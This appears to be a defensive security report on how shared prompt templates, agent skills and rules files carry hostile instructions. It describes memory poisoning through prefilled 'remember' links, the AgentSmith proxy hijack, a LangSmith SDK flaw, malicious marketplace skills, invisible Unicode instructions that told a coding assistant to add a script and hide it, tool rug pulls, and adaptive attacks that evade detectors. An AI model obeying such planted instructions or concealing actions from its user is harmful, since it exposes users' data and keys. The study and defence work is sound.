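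Users would often have had no sign that anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash completed 65.2% of the users' own tasks under attack, while the attacks succeeded in 55.6% of runs. Xie and colleagues note that in cross-session attacks generally, the attacker's goal can be a side effect of a task that the agent completes as the user asked.

Most of this evidence comes from a simulation in which another model invented the tools' responses. The researchers excluded any attack that an agent could not carry out even when the user directly requested it, so the rates cover only attacks known to be feasible. They repeated the experiment in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working file, database and web tools in isolated folders. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The attacks therefore also work with real tools, but 150 tasks with one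 fixed form of hostile text cannot show how often real projects would be affected.

### How users and agents save hostile text

Microsoft (2026) describes companies that use a "Summarize with AI" button to get users to unknowingly save an instruction that works against them. The button is a link that opens an assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The user sees the summary they wanted, but if the assistant also obeys the second part of the request, it saves the company's claim alongside the user's own preferences.

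Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different requests of this kind in links from email traffic. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some companies tried to store a whole advertisement, with the product's features and selling points, rather than only a request for trust. Website owners can generate the links with free tools, which are advertised as a way to make assistants cite a site more often.

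These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants saved the text or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Xie and colleagues' results on preferences also suggest that a bare request to favour a company may often fail. The stored advertisements could be more effective because they present their claims as facts.

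A company that only wants more citations can still make an assistant easier for others to attack. Microsoft points out that many of these companies' sites carry comments or forum posts. If an assistant treats the site as trusted, it may give extra weight to a hostile instruction that a stranger has posted there.

A malicious instruction can also come from a copied prompt. A user might find a long prompt for writing job applications on a forum and paste it into a chat once, without saving it as a template. If one line tells the assistant to remember something, that line can outlast the chat. Microsoft advises users to look for wording such as "remember" or "from now on" before pasting. This is practical for a short prompt, but people often copy long ones because they do not want to work through the details. Saving such a prompt as custom instructions is riskier still, since the platform then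 loads all of it in every chat.

Agents can save hostile text without the user pasting or clicking anything. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents that read a hostile instruction in a tool's output updated a skill in 81.3% of runs and their memory in 84.1%. In about half of the memory runs, the agent updated its memory but the attack did not succeed during the test. Someone who checked only the agent's actions would have counted these runs as safe, even though the agent might have saved an instruction that could take effect later.

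The same could happen with the instruction files of coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md. An agent with permission to edit project files may be able to edit this one too, and a web page it reads could contain an instruction to record a new "project convention" there. Once someone accepts the change into the team's shared copy, colleagues' agents would load it as well. Requiring a person to approve the exact wording of every change to instruction files would interrupt this process. A summary would not be enough, because "updated project notes" could describe either a useful correction or an attack.

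Security researchers often call such attacks memory poisoning. Microsoft uses the term when an outsider inserts unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. Xie and colleagues use it to identify the store that an attacker has corrupted, and use "cross-session stored prompt injection" for the whole path from entry to effect. A "remember" link that changes a later recommendation is both. If the assistant saves the text but never uses it, the link has poisoned its memory without completing a cross-session attack. But an agent that writes a hostile line into CLAUDE.md can complete a cross-session attack without touching the assistant's memory feature.

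Clearing an assistant's saved memories may leave a malicious instruction in its custom instructions, skills or project files. Before starting another conversation, a user who has clicked a suspicious link or pasted a doubtful prompt should check every store the assistant could write to.

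## What can go wrong when templates are shared or imported

A template from a public library often includes more than its text. Platforms store the author's settings with it so that it works the same way for everyone, and a skill can include programs. A user who reads the text carefully may therefore miss the part that causes harm.

### What a shared template carries besides text

| Part of the import | Legitimate purpose | What a hostile author can do with it |
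|---|---|---|
| Model settings | Use the model the prompt was written for | Choose a less reliable model or unsuitable settings |
| Server address | Reach a company's own model or proxy | Receive every request, including the user's API key |
| Tool permissions | Spare the user from confirming routine steps | Let the agent act without asking |
| Scripts | Convert files or do calculations | Run a program with the user's own rights |
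| Serialised objects | Recreate the author's configuration in another program | Choose how part of that program behaves |

Serialisation converts an object in a running program, such as a configured connection to a model, into text that another program can use to recreate it. Loading the text creates working objects in that program, even though the text looks like data.

Users can easily mistake a skill's list of tools for a limit on what the skill may do. The list only approves those tools in advance, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026). In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. Of 6,061 skills whose settings the researchers could read, only 770 had such a list, and 457 of those understated what the skill could do. The format also has no way to declare that a skill reads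 passwords or keys.

### AgentSmith: a prompt that redirected its users' requests

LangSmith's public hub lets visitors try a published prompt before copying it. In June 2025, Noma Security described a flaw, which it named AgentSmith, that let a prompt's author read everything these visitors sent. The Hacker News reports a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

The attack used a LangSmith setting called Proxy Provider, which connects a prompt to any server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The attacker entered their own server's address and published the prompt, whose wording could be ordinary. When a visitor clicked "Try It" and typed a question, LangSmith sent the request to the attacker's server. That server could forward the request to a real model and return the answer, so the visitor would notice nothing unusual.

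The attacker could collect the visitor's prompts, documents, images, voice recordings and API keys, including OpenAI keys. With a stolen key, they could use up an organisation's quota, run up its bill and possibly reach other data in its OpenAI account. The attacker could also change the answers. Alger (2025) reports in *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* that Noma showed the proxy could impersonate the model.

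The risk was greater for an organisation that cloned the prompt into its own workspace, because the clone kept the attacker's server address. Everyone who used the clone would have continued to send data there.

Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. LangChain made a change on its servers and added a warning that appears when someone clones a prompt that has a custom proxy. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* adds that the descriptions of such prompts now carry a permanent banner.

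LangChain said that the flaw affected only people who chose to interact with malicious public prompts, "a small subset of our user base", and that private agents and enterprise deployments were unaffected. Alger reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. But LangChain's statement did not include a number of users, and an organisation that had cloned a malicious prompt before the fix would not have seen the new warning. Thomas Richards of the security company Black Duck advised anyone who had used a malicious proxy to replace their keys and check their logs.

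### CVE-2026-45134: fetching a public prompt from a program

A banner can warn someone browsing the hub, but applications load many prompts through code that runs unattended. Developers write this code with LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made functions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) describes a flaw in how the SDK fetched public prompts. Corgea's *LangSmith SDK* lists this flaw as CVE-2026-45134, with a severity of 7.1.

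A program requested a public prompt by its owner and name. LangSmith returned a manifest, a file that could contain serialised LangChain objects as well as the prompt's text. The SDK then created those objects with whatever settings the publisher had chosen. LangChain intends prompts to carry settings such as a model name or server address, but the SDK mistakenly treated a stranger's manifest like one from the developer's own organisation.

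A hostile publisher could therefore redirect the application's requests to their own server, as in AgentSmith. Those requests might contain system prompts, retrieved documents and keys for the model provider. The publisher could also make the application's server contact an address of their choice. This attack, called server-side request forgery, can expose internal systems that accept requests from that server but not from the internet.

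Two optional settings made the flaw more dangerous. One let a manifest read the server's environment variables and any passwords stored there. The other, which is off by default, let a manifest create more kinds of object, though an allowlist still limited which ones. OSV does not report that a manifest could run arbitrary code.

Since version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript, the SDK has fetched public prompts only if the developer sets a flag, called dangerously_pull_public_prompt in Python. By setting it, the developer acknowledges that the prompt comes from outside the organisation, and the flag's name makes the risk easy to spot in a code review. But the flag does not check the prompt. OSV advises developers to set it only after reviewing the prompt's contents, and not merely because they trust the publisher's account.

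The SDK still fetches prompts from the developer's own organisation without the flag, but OSV warns that these prompts are not inherently safe. An attacker with a leaked LangSmith key or a colleague's account could save a prompt that redirects the organisation's traffic, and applications would load it without an additional warning.

OSV advises organisations to treat prompts as executable configuration and to review and audit them like application code. Such review makes a prompt registry less convenient, because people use one partly to change prompts without releasing a new version of the application. A team could reduce the extra work by letting editors change the wording freely and requiring a second approval only for changes to the server address or model, but this would not catch hostile wording.

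### How many shared skills are careless or hostile

People install skills from marketplaces that may do little to check them. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill for making GIF images could download and run ransomware.

Four studies from 2026 tried to measure how common such skills are. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked for risky patterns without running the skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake passwords to see whether the skills sent them anywhere. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Context Matters*, compared several scanners and then checked whether flagged skills fitted the software projects around them. Pandey and colleagues had an LLM read every file and ran nearly all the skills, whether or not they looked suspicious.

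| Study | Skills examined | Share flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, collected in December 2025 | 26.1% with at least one weakness, 5.2% with a severe one | Not tested |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, collected in January 2026 | 4.4% | 157 skills (0.16%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180, collected by March 2026 | 3.8–41.9%, depending on the scanner and marketplace | None; 15 of 2,887 flagged cases still looked suspicious |
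| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309, scanned in July and August 2026 | 5.4% as possible threats, 49.0% as risky | Human review unfinished |

The large percentages mostly count skills that could cause harm, whether or not their developers intended it. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that their method cannot reliably distinguish malicious code from careless code. In a sample they sorted by hand, the most common weakness was a dependency (other software that a skill needs) without a fixed version number. This is usually poor maintenance, but a script that reads API keys from the environment could be normal configuration or theft.

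A skill can be risky even if its author is honest. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills that could read private data, take in untrusted text and send data out. An attacker who planted an instruction in that text might be able to use the skill to steal the data. Four in five of the skills with the two highest risk levels showed no sign of hostile intent. The researchers also read 140 skills that their system had rated harmless and found no attacks it had missed.

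About a third of the 5.4% of skills that Pandey and colleagues flagged as possible threats were openly published hacking tools rather than secret attacks, and security testers may use such tools legitimately. The researchers also chose skills of medium popularity, so their figures do not describe the marketplaces as a whole.

The 157 confirmed skills show deliberate attacks most clearly. One offered a calculator but opened a connection that let the attacker control the user's computer. Another sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email. Of the weaknesses in these skills, 84.2% were in the instruction file rather than the scripts. A single actor had published 54.1% of the skills, many of which imitated known brands. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

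The true number of malicious skills in that collection was probably higher. The researchers ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds. They later examined 413 of the 4,130 skills they had not confirmed as malicious and judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, which suggests about 80 in total. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the test. The study does not establish how many of these were hostile, so the real share of malicious skills could be well above 0.16%.

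Attacks can also be concentrated in one marketplace. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that a campaign called ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the marketplace ClawHub, roughly 20% of its contents. That would mean ClawHub held about 4,000 skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 there on 9 March, so Cisco's percentage probably describes an earlier date. Eight hundred skills would be about 4% of the March total. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not collect skills from ClawHub, so their much lower rate does not contradict Cisco's report.

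### Hidden characters in rules files

A person who reads an instruction file in full may still miss part of it, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. Some have everyday uses, such as joining letters or marking the direction of writing. One group contains an invisible copy of each letter of the ordinary alphabet, so an attacker can use it to write whole sentences that most programs do not display but a model can still read.

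Karliner (2025) demonstrated this attack for Pillar Security in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* and called it the Rules File Backdoor. A rules file gives a coding assistant standing instructions, as CLAUDE.md does for Claude Code, and developers publish such files for others to copy. Karliner's file appeared to contain only harmless advice about web pages but also held an invisible instruction.

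When Karliner asked the coding assistant Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from a server that the attacker controlled. It did not mention the script because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The same method worked with GitHub Copilot. GitHub's page for approving changes did not show the hidden text either, so a reviewer could have accepted the file into a shared project. People who copied the project would often have copied the instruction too. The reference list of Karliner's article also contains an invisible instruction to AI systems that read the page.

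Pillar Security told Cursor about the attack on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this position after receiving a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users were responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

The vendors had a point, because the added script was visible to anyone who read the finished page. But users cannot reasonably be held responsible for reviewing an instruction that their software does not show them. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) began displaying a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. It advises readers to open these files in an editor that shows the characters and check whether they are necessary. The warning appears only on GitHub's website, so it does not help someone who copies a rules file from a forum.

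Platforms could remove Unicode tag characters, which form an invisible alphabet, from imported templates with little loss. Removing every invisible character would damage some emoji and text in languages such as Persian, because both need invisible joining characters.

Hidden text seems to be a minor part of the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded 632 weaknesses in the 157 malicious skills they studied, and only 16 involved instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. Many attackers apparently see no need to hide text because they expect nobody to read the file.

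### Changes after approval

Users may later receive a different text from the one a reviewer approved. This can happen whenever a program fetches a LangSmith prompt without naming a commit. The "dangerously" flag does not prevent this, because it stays in the program's code when the publisher changes the prompt.

Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) describes the problem for tools from MCP servers. In its example, a user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper, and the provider later alters it to find and upload financial documents. Applications typically do not recheck the tool's definition or ask the user to approve it again. *MCP-38* (2026) attributes this partly to the protocol, which does not identify a definition by a hash of its contents.

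*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduced such a change within a single session. A test server listed a harmless tool, the user approved it, and the next listing contained a hostile description. The protocol did not signal the change. The study also hid text in invisible characters, which were missing from the user's approval screen but present in the data for the model.

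These studies examined tools, not saved prompts, and the last study did not measure whether models would follow the injected instructions. An MCP server's prompts probably have the same weakness, since the server supplies their text too. A server could also send one text to a reviewer and another to everyone else.

An outsider may be able to replace a skill's text without the author's help. Holzbauer and colleagues found that two marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, list skills but leave the files on GitHub. If an author changes their GitHub account name, GitHub forwards requests from the old address to the new one. But someone else can then register the old name and create a project with the same title, and users who install the skill will receive that person's files. GitHub prevents this for projects above a certain number of downloads.

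The researchers found 121 skills exposed in this way, through seven abandoned projects. Among the skills with download figures, the median was 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the account names themselves to keep attackers from taking them.

A skill can also change through its dependencies while its own files stay the same. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with dependencies had at least one without a fixed version. Each new installation may then fetch whatever version is current, including one that an attacker has altered.

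*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the history of 3,159 skills and found that most revisions changed a rule or procedure, so reviewers cannot assume that updates are minor. Reviewers should also check files such as CLAUDE.md, which developers were more likely than usual to change in the same commit as a skill.

### Safer ways to import a template

Fetching a fixed version by its hash is the most direct protection against changes after approval. In LangSmith, a developer who has reviewed a public prompt can name the exact commit and set the flag for it:

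```
client.pull_prompt("owner/name:commit_hash",
                   dangerously_pull_public_prompt=True)
```

If a program loads a template by its commit hash, the publisher's later edits do not reach the program. This also protects against the takeover of an abandoned GitHub project, because the new owner cannot put different files under the old hash. Using a commit hash is less convenient for skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that ClawHub was the only marketplace it studied that provided version information. Users of the others have to find the right commit in the author's repository.

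A hash covers only the files in the import, so it can't detect a change to a program that those files download. Downloading a program from elsewhere and running it was the most common technique in the 157 malicious skills, accounting for 159 of the 632 weaknesses. An MCP server's prompt is also difficult to pin, because the server may fill in the slots itself, so the text can legitimately differ each time.

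**Importing the text without its settings** would have stopped the redirection in both LangSmith cases. The platform would keep the words and slots, discard the server address, and ask the user to choose a model. The user would lose settings that the author had tuned, but could review them and add them back. Hostile wording in the template would still be imported.

Importing only the text of a skill, without its scripts, gives limited protection. It would be practical in many cases, since 88.5% of the skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined had no scripts. But an agent following the instructions could still write and run the same commands, and most of the weaknesses in the confirmed malicious skills were in the instructions.

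Public imports should be off by default, as they now are in LangSmith's SDK. Most applications need only their own organisation's prompts, so the restriction does not affect them. In a chat application, an administrator could approve individual templates instead of allowing everything in a public library. But if people have to override the restriction every day, they will probably start doing it without thinking.

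An organisation that keeps a local copy of a template can review it once and keep outsiders from changing it. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces store permanent copies, which can offer similar protection. ClawHub already distributes skills from its own servers. This reduces the risk that someone takes over an abandoned project, but ClawHavoc shows that it does not keep out skills that were malicious from the start.

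Local copies can also become outdated. According to *From Registry to Repository* (2026), 53% of skills received no updates after being adopted, so a correction by the original author may never reach the copy. The organisation needs someone to watch for new versions and review them.

An agent may also edit a local copy. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a skill stay unchanged during a session. If the agent tries to edit it, a person has to approve the change, and the system records hashes of the text before and after. The new version then needs another check before the next session.

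Knowing who published a template helps users avoid imitations and lets a marketplace remove everything from a hostile account. Verified names would have helped against the actor who published over half of the confirmed malicious skills under imitated brand names. Skills.sh does not require publishers to log in. It lists a skill when someone installs it through the marketplace's command-line tool with usage reporting on. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require a GitHub account, but an attacker can create a new account or steal an established one.

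Users can't reliably treat popularity as a substitute for a verified publisher. On one marketplace, Pandey and colleagues found no consistent relation between a skill's stars and signs of hostile intent. On ClawHub, the most downloaded skills had fewer such signs than the least downloaded. On both marketplaces, however, popular skills were more likely to be risky, because they tended to do more.

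## How well review and scanning detect malicious templates

A publisher's name and a template's popularity do not show whether the template is safe, so a platform also has to examine the template itself. It can do this whenever an author saves, edits or publishes the template, and each time someone runs it.

### What each check can see

| When the platform checks | What it can examine | What it cannot examine |
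|---|---|---|
| On saving | The template string, including hidden characters and engine notation | The audience and the values |
| On publishing | The template string, its stated purpose and audience, and the tools and settings it requests | The values |
| On each edit | The differences from the last approved version | The values |
| On each use | The finished text, including the values and the user's own data | How the template would behave with other values |

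The finished prompt exists only when someone runs the template. Scanning it then can find an attack in a document that fills a slot, or an instruction that a conditional template adds only for a targeted user. But the scanner has to read the user's private documents, and the user has to wait for the result, so there is rarely time for human review.

If a template string's hash still matches the version a reviewer approved, the platform can check only the values inserted into it and the finished text. An MCP server can send different text each time, so its prompts need a full check on every use.

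NVIDIA recommends that applications that store data and later add it to prompts limit the length of entries, parse them into a fixed format and flag unusual ones for manual review. This works well for data such as a list of favourite books, but a template's wording can be of any length and on any subject, so a platform can apply such strict rules only to the slot names and settings.

### Four small detectors against stored instructions

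Xie and colleagues tested four freely available detectors on their cross-session attacks. They ran each detector on the hostile text when it first reached the agent, and again when it returned to the model's input in a later session. The second test included only attacks whose text had returned in this way.

| Detector | Detected when planted | Detected when activated |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
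| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

PIGuard did best but missed 85% of attacks when they first appeared and 64% when they reappeared. The comparison does not include false alarms.

Developers train detectors such as PIGuard on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Llama Guard on categories of unsafe content. A stored sentence giving the wrong refund deadline resembles neither the attacks nor the unsafe content, because it contains no threat, forbidden subject or order to ignore earlier instructions. To recognise it as an attack, a detector would need information about the real deadline or the sentence's source. It would also need the source to classify "always recommend this supplier", which could be an advertiser's plant or the user's own preference.

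These results may not apply to stronger reviewers. Two of the detectors have only 86 million parameters, far fewer than a modern LLM. An LLM reviewer can also compare a template with its stated purpose and explain why it flagged the template.

### Why templates are harder to screen than documents

A scanner can treat any instruction addressed to an AI assistant in a sales report as suspicious, because a sales report doesn't need such instructions. A template consists largely of instructions, so the reviewer has to decide whether they suit the template's stated purpose and the people who will use it.

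The same instruction can be legitimate in one template but not in another. "Email the result to this address" may be the purpose of a template for sending weekly reports, but it doesn't belong in one for summarising contracts. An instruction to praise one company's products is normal in that company's sales assistant but dishonest in a tool for comparing suppliers. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts openly offensive skills in a separate category because whether they count as malicious depends on context.

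Searching for typical attack phrases is unreliable even in documents. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of a large public web archive for 3,963 such phrases. They found 27,860 matches but confirmed only 12,075 as real injections. False matches typically came from pages about prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles. The proportion of false matches could be even higher in a template library, where authors may have good reason to write "ignore the earlier formatting rules".

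### What LLM-based reviewers catch and miss

The most detailed evidence on stronger reviewers comes from agent skills, whose instruction files resemble saved templates. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners, including four used by public marketplaces, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some scanners apply only fixed rules, while others also consult an LLM or have an LLM agent read the files. The table shows selected results.

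| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

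Adding an LLM to fixed rules helped most with attacks written in ordinary language, which most resemble malicious templates. On one set of these attacks, Cisco's fixed rules detected 7.5% of the malicious skills, and adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%.

More expensive models did not reliably give better reviews. Skill-vetter cost about 51 cents per skill with GPT-5.4 and roughly a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6. With GPT-5.4, it detected slightly more malicious skills but flagged nearly five times as many harmless ones.

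The LLM-based scanners detected the attack but let it through in 64–90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter detected malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill's files contained no program to carry them out. Saved prompts usually contain no program either, so a reviewer that reasons this way could approve many malicious templates. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed one prompt injection because it treated the skill's instruction file as trusted. It also found instructions to bias company valuations but classed them as a compliance matter.

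False alarms often came from judging an action without considering its purpose. A skill for making phone calls failed the scan because it sent a key to the service that had issued the key, which is how such services identify their customers. About a tenth of the false findings concerned text that merely sounded like an attack. In one case, the scanner flagged a skill for attempting to bypass permissions because the skill told the agent to start the next phase of a task without asking the user.

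Yang and colleagues then added guidance on these mistakes to skill-vetter's instructions. On 150 harmless skills from one collection, the average number of false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from 66 to 9. The scanner also missed fewer attacks. This is good evidence that an LLM reviewer needs clear criteria. The gains were less reliable on a collection the researchers had not used to analyse the mistakes, where the improved scanner still missed about 32 of 154 malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 114 with Qwen3.6.

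An LLM reviewer may also give different verdicts on the same template. The researchers ran each LLM-based scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on a particularly difficult set of real skills. AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64% of the skills and skill-vetter's for 33%. If a platform lets authors resubmit an unchanged template, a malicious one may pass on the second or third attempt.

### Why false-positive rates vary so much

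*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) also tested Cisco's scanner, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner flagged 33 of the harmless skills by default and 40 with a small LLM added, a much higher rate than Yang and colleagues found. The two studies used different skills and different LLMs.

A scanner can look more accurate than it is, depending on which harmless skills it is tested on. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 artificial skills built to contain nothing malicious, but acknowledges that real skills, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

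*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) combined skills from 13 public sources and tested classifiers on sources excluded from their training data. The strongest classifier, which uses the words in a skill, detected 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar skills as malicious. Ready-made scanners with very few false alarms detected only a small fraction of the attacks.

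Running a skill can help distinguish suspicious wording from harmful behaviour. Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent try each skill in a sandbox with dummy data. The sandbox blocked dangerous actions and recorded what the skill had requested. An LLM then assessed this record, the skill's files and the results of fixed rules. The combined system detected 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged only five of the 60 harmless ones. A platform could test a template similarly, with a dummy document and imitation tools, but the test could miss an instruction that takes effect only after a specific trigger.

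### When malicious templates are rare

Even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections, because most submissions are harmless. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 templates, of which 50 are malicious. It uses a detector that catches 14.8% of attacks, as PIGuard did when Xie and colleagues planted theirs, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of harmless templates. The share of flagged templates that are really malicious is

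$$\frac{50 \times 0.148}{50 \times 0.148 + 9{,}950 \times 0.01} = \frac{7.4}{106.9} \approx 7\%$$

The detector catches about 7 malicious templates, misses 43 and flags about 100 harmless ones.

The 1% rate is plausible for a good scanner. *SkillGate* (2026) reports on a scanner that detected 76.9% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of 1,500 harmless ones. Two other scanners in the same test flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the harmless files. The next table applies different detectors' rates to the same 10,000 submissions.

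| Rates used | Malicious, caught | Malicious, missed | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard's detection rate, assumed 1% false positives | 7 | 43 | 100 | 7% |
| SkillGate | 38 | 12 | 112 | 25% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 47 | 3 | 627 | 7% |

Skill-vetter catches far more attacks than the first detector, but about the same proportion of its warnings are correct. That rate may be acceptable if people review every warning before the platform acts, but automatic rejection would turn away more than 600 honest authors.

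Attacks may also be rarer than this example assumes. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed malicious skills at a rate of about 16 in 10,000. At that rate, only about 2% of skill-vetter's warnings would be correct.

Users of the ClawHub marketplace already see many warnings. Yang and colleagues collected its published scan reports and found that one scanner, NVIDIA's skillspector, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. Holzbauer and colleagues reported that two other scanners there flagged 41.9% and 36.2%. When almost half of the skills carry a warning, users have little reason to take any one warning seriously.

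### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Published detection rates are usually measured on attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. But a malicious author can test different wordings until one passes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including four detectors, against attacks that adapted to the defence. A program proposed an attack, received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and used them to improve its next attempt. When the detectors protected an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, these attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A standard, non-adaptive attack never succeeded against PIGuard in the same setting. Human competitors also got past every detector, and combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

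PIGuard's resistance also came with a large drop in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 74% without a detector to 39% with PIGuard. The study tested text that an agent retrieves while working, so these percentages may not apply to saved templates.

Several marketplace scanners are open source, so an attacker can run them privately before submitting a template, even if the platform hides its confidence scores. ClawHub also publishes its scan results. A platform could tell rejected authors less and limit how often they can resubmit, but honest authors would then find it harder to correct mistakes.

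Updating a detector after an attack can increase its false alarms. In an experiment in *CAITLYN* (2026), an LLM agent that could read a detector's rules rewrote blocked attacks, and 38 of the rewrites got through. The updated detector caught all 38, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. With 9,950 harmless templates, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 40 to about 199. The agent did not get a chance to adapt to the updated detector, which may have been just as easy to evade.

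Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which seem to be common among malicious skills.

### A human review procedure

A human reviewer can ask an author what a template is for and reject the template if the answer doesn't explain its contents. The following procedure addresses the failures described so far, although none of these studies tested it as a whole.

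1. **State the purpose.** The author says what the template does and who will use it. The platform lists every tool, permission, model and server address that the template requests.
2. **Read the raw text.** The reviewer sees the template string itself, with hidden characters made visible, instead of a formatted preview.
3. **Compare versions.** For an edited template, the platform marks every difference from the last approved version. A comparison with the latest draft could miss a hostile line that the author had added several drafts earlier.
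4. **Question what does not fit.** The reviewer checks each instruction and requested tool against the stated purpose. A template for summarising contracts should not need to send email.
5. **Test every branch.** The reviewer reads the conditions in the template string and renders it with inputs that make each one true and then false.
6. **Approve one exact version.** The approval applies to a single hash and covers the settings as well as the words. Any edit needs a new review before other people can run it.

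Testing every combination of conditions in a template can become impractical, since ten independent yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. The reviewer can ask the author to split such a template into several simpler ones, which are also easier for users to understand.

The reviewer also needs to know the subject. Someone in the legal department is more likely than a security engineer to notice that a contract template leaves out an important kind of clause, but less likely to question a server address. Even specialists may disagree about intent. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, they agreed that only 95 were malicious. They judged 34 harmless and the other 28 risky or suspicious without clear malicious intent.

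### The cost of review and the danger of fatigue

If each review takes ten minutes, reading all 10,000 templates in the example would take about 1,670 hours. Reading only the 107 that the first detector flagged would take 18 hours but leave 43 malicious templates unread. Reading those that skill-vetter flagged would take roughly 112 hours and leave only about three malicious templates unread.

Frequent false alarms also make reviewers less careful. If 93 of every 100 warnings are wrong, a reviewer learns to expect harmless templates and may approve the next one after a quick glance. A platform can measure this by occasionally adding a known malicious template to the queue and recording whether the reviewer catches it.

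Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches with the same wording and context so they did not have to judge every copy separately. Two people divided the work and cross-checked a sample of 200 entries from each. Reviewers of a template library could likewise check exact copies once. Near-copies need more care because a malicious author may change only one line of a trusted template, so the reviewer needs to see the changed line beside the original.

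Most organisations will have to choose which templates get a full human review. The strongest candidates are templates that many people use, that load automatically or that give an agent access to tools. An automatic scan is usually enough for a prompt that has no tools and that only its author can run, until the author wants to share it.

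## How to limit the damage from a template that passes review

A reviewer who reads thousands of templates will eventually approve a malicious one, and a filter that checks the finished text may miss it too. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares recognising a fully developed attack to recognising a lie, often without the context needed to do so. A platform therefore needs limits that hold even when the model follows a malicious template's instructions.

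### Keeping users and organisations apart

Vercel's *Building secure AI agents* advises developers to scope tools tightly to the user or tenant (one customer organisation on a shared platform). The server should take the user and tenant IDs from the login session and attach them to every tool call. If the model supplies the IDs instead, an attacker can write a template that instructs it to use someone else's.

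Caches need the same separation. A platform may save finished answers to avoid paying twice for the same request. If it looks up saved answers only by template and question, one user can receive an answer built from another user's documents. The lookup should also include the user, the organisation and the template version.

A template run should write only to the memory and files of the person who started it. If a team shares one memory, a single run of a hostile template can change everyone's later answers, much as one planted entry can in the shared retrieval databases NVIDIA describes. When one organisation shares a template with another, the recipient should get a copy and review it for itself.

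Within an organisation, a shared template should run with the user's rights, but never with more than it declared:

$$R_{\text{run}} = R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{declared}}$$

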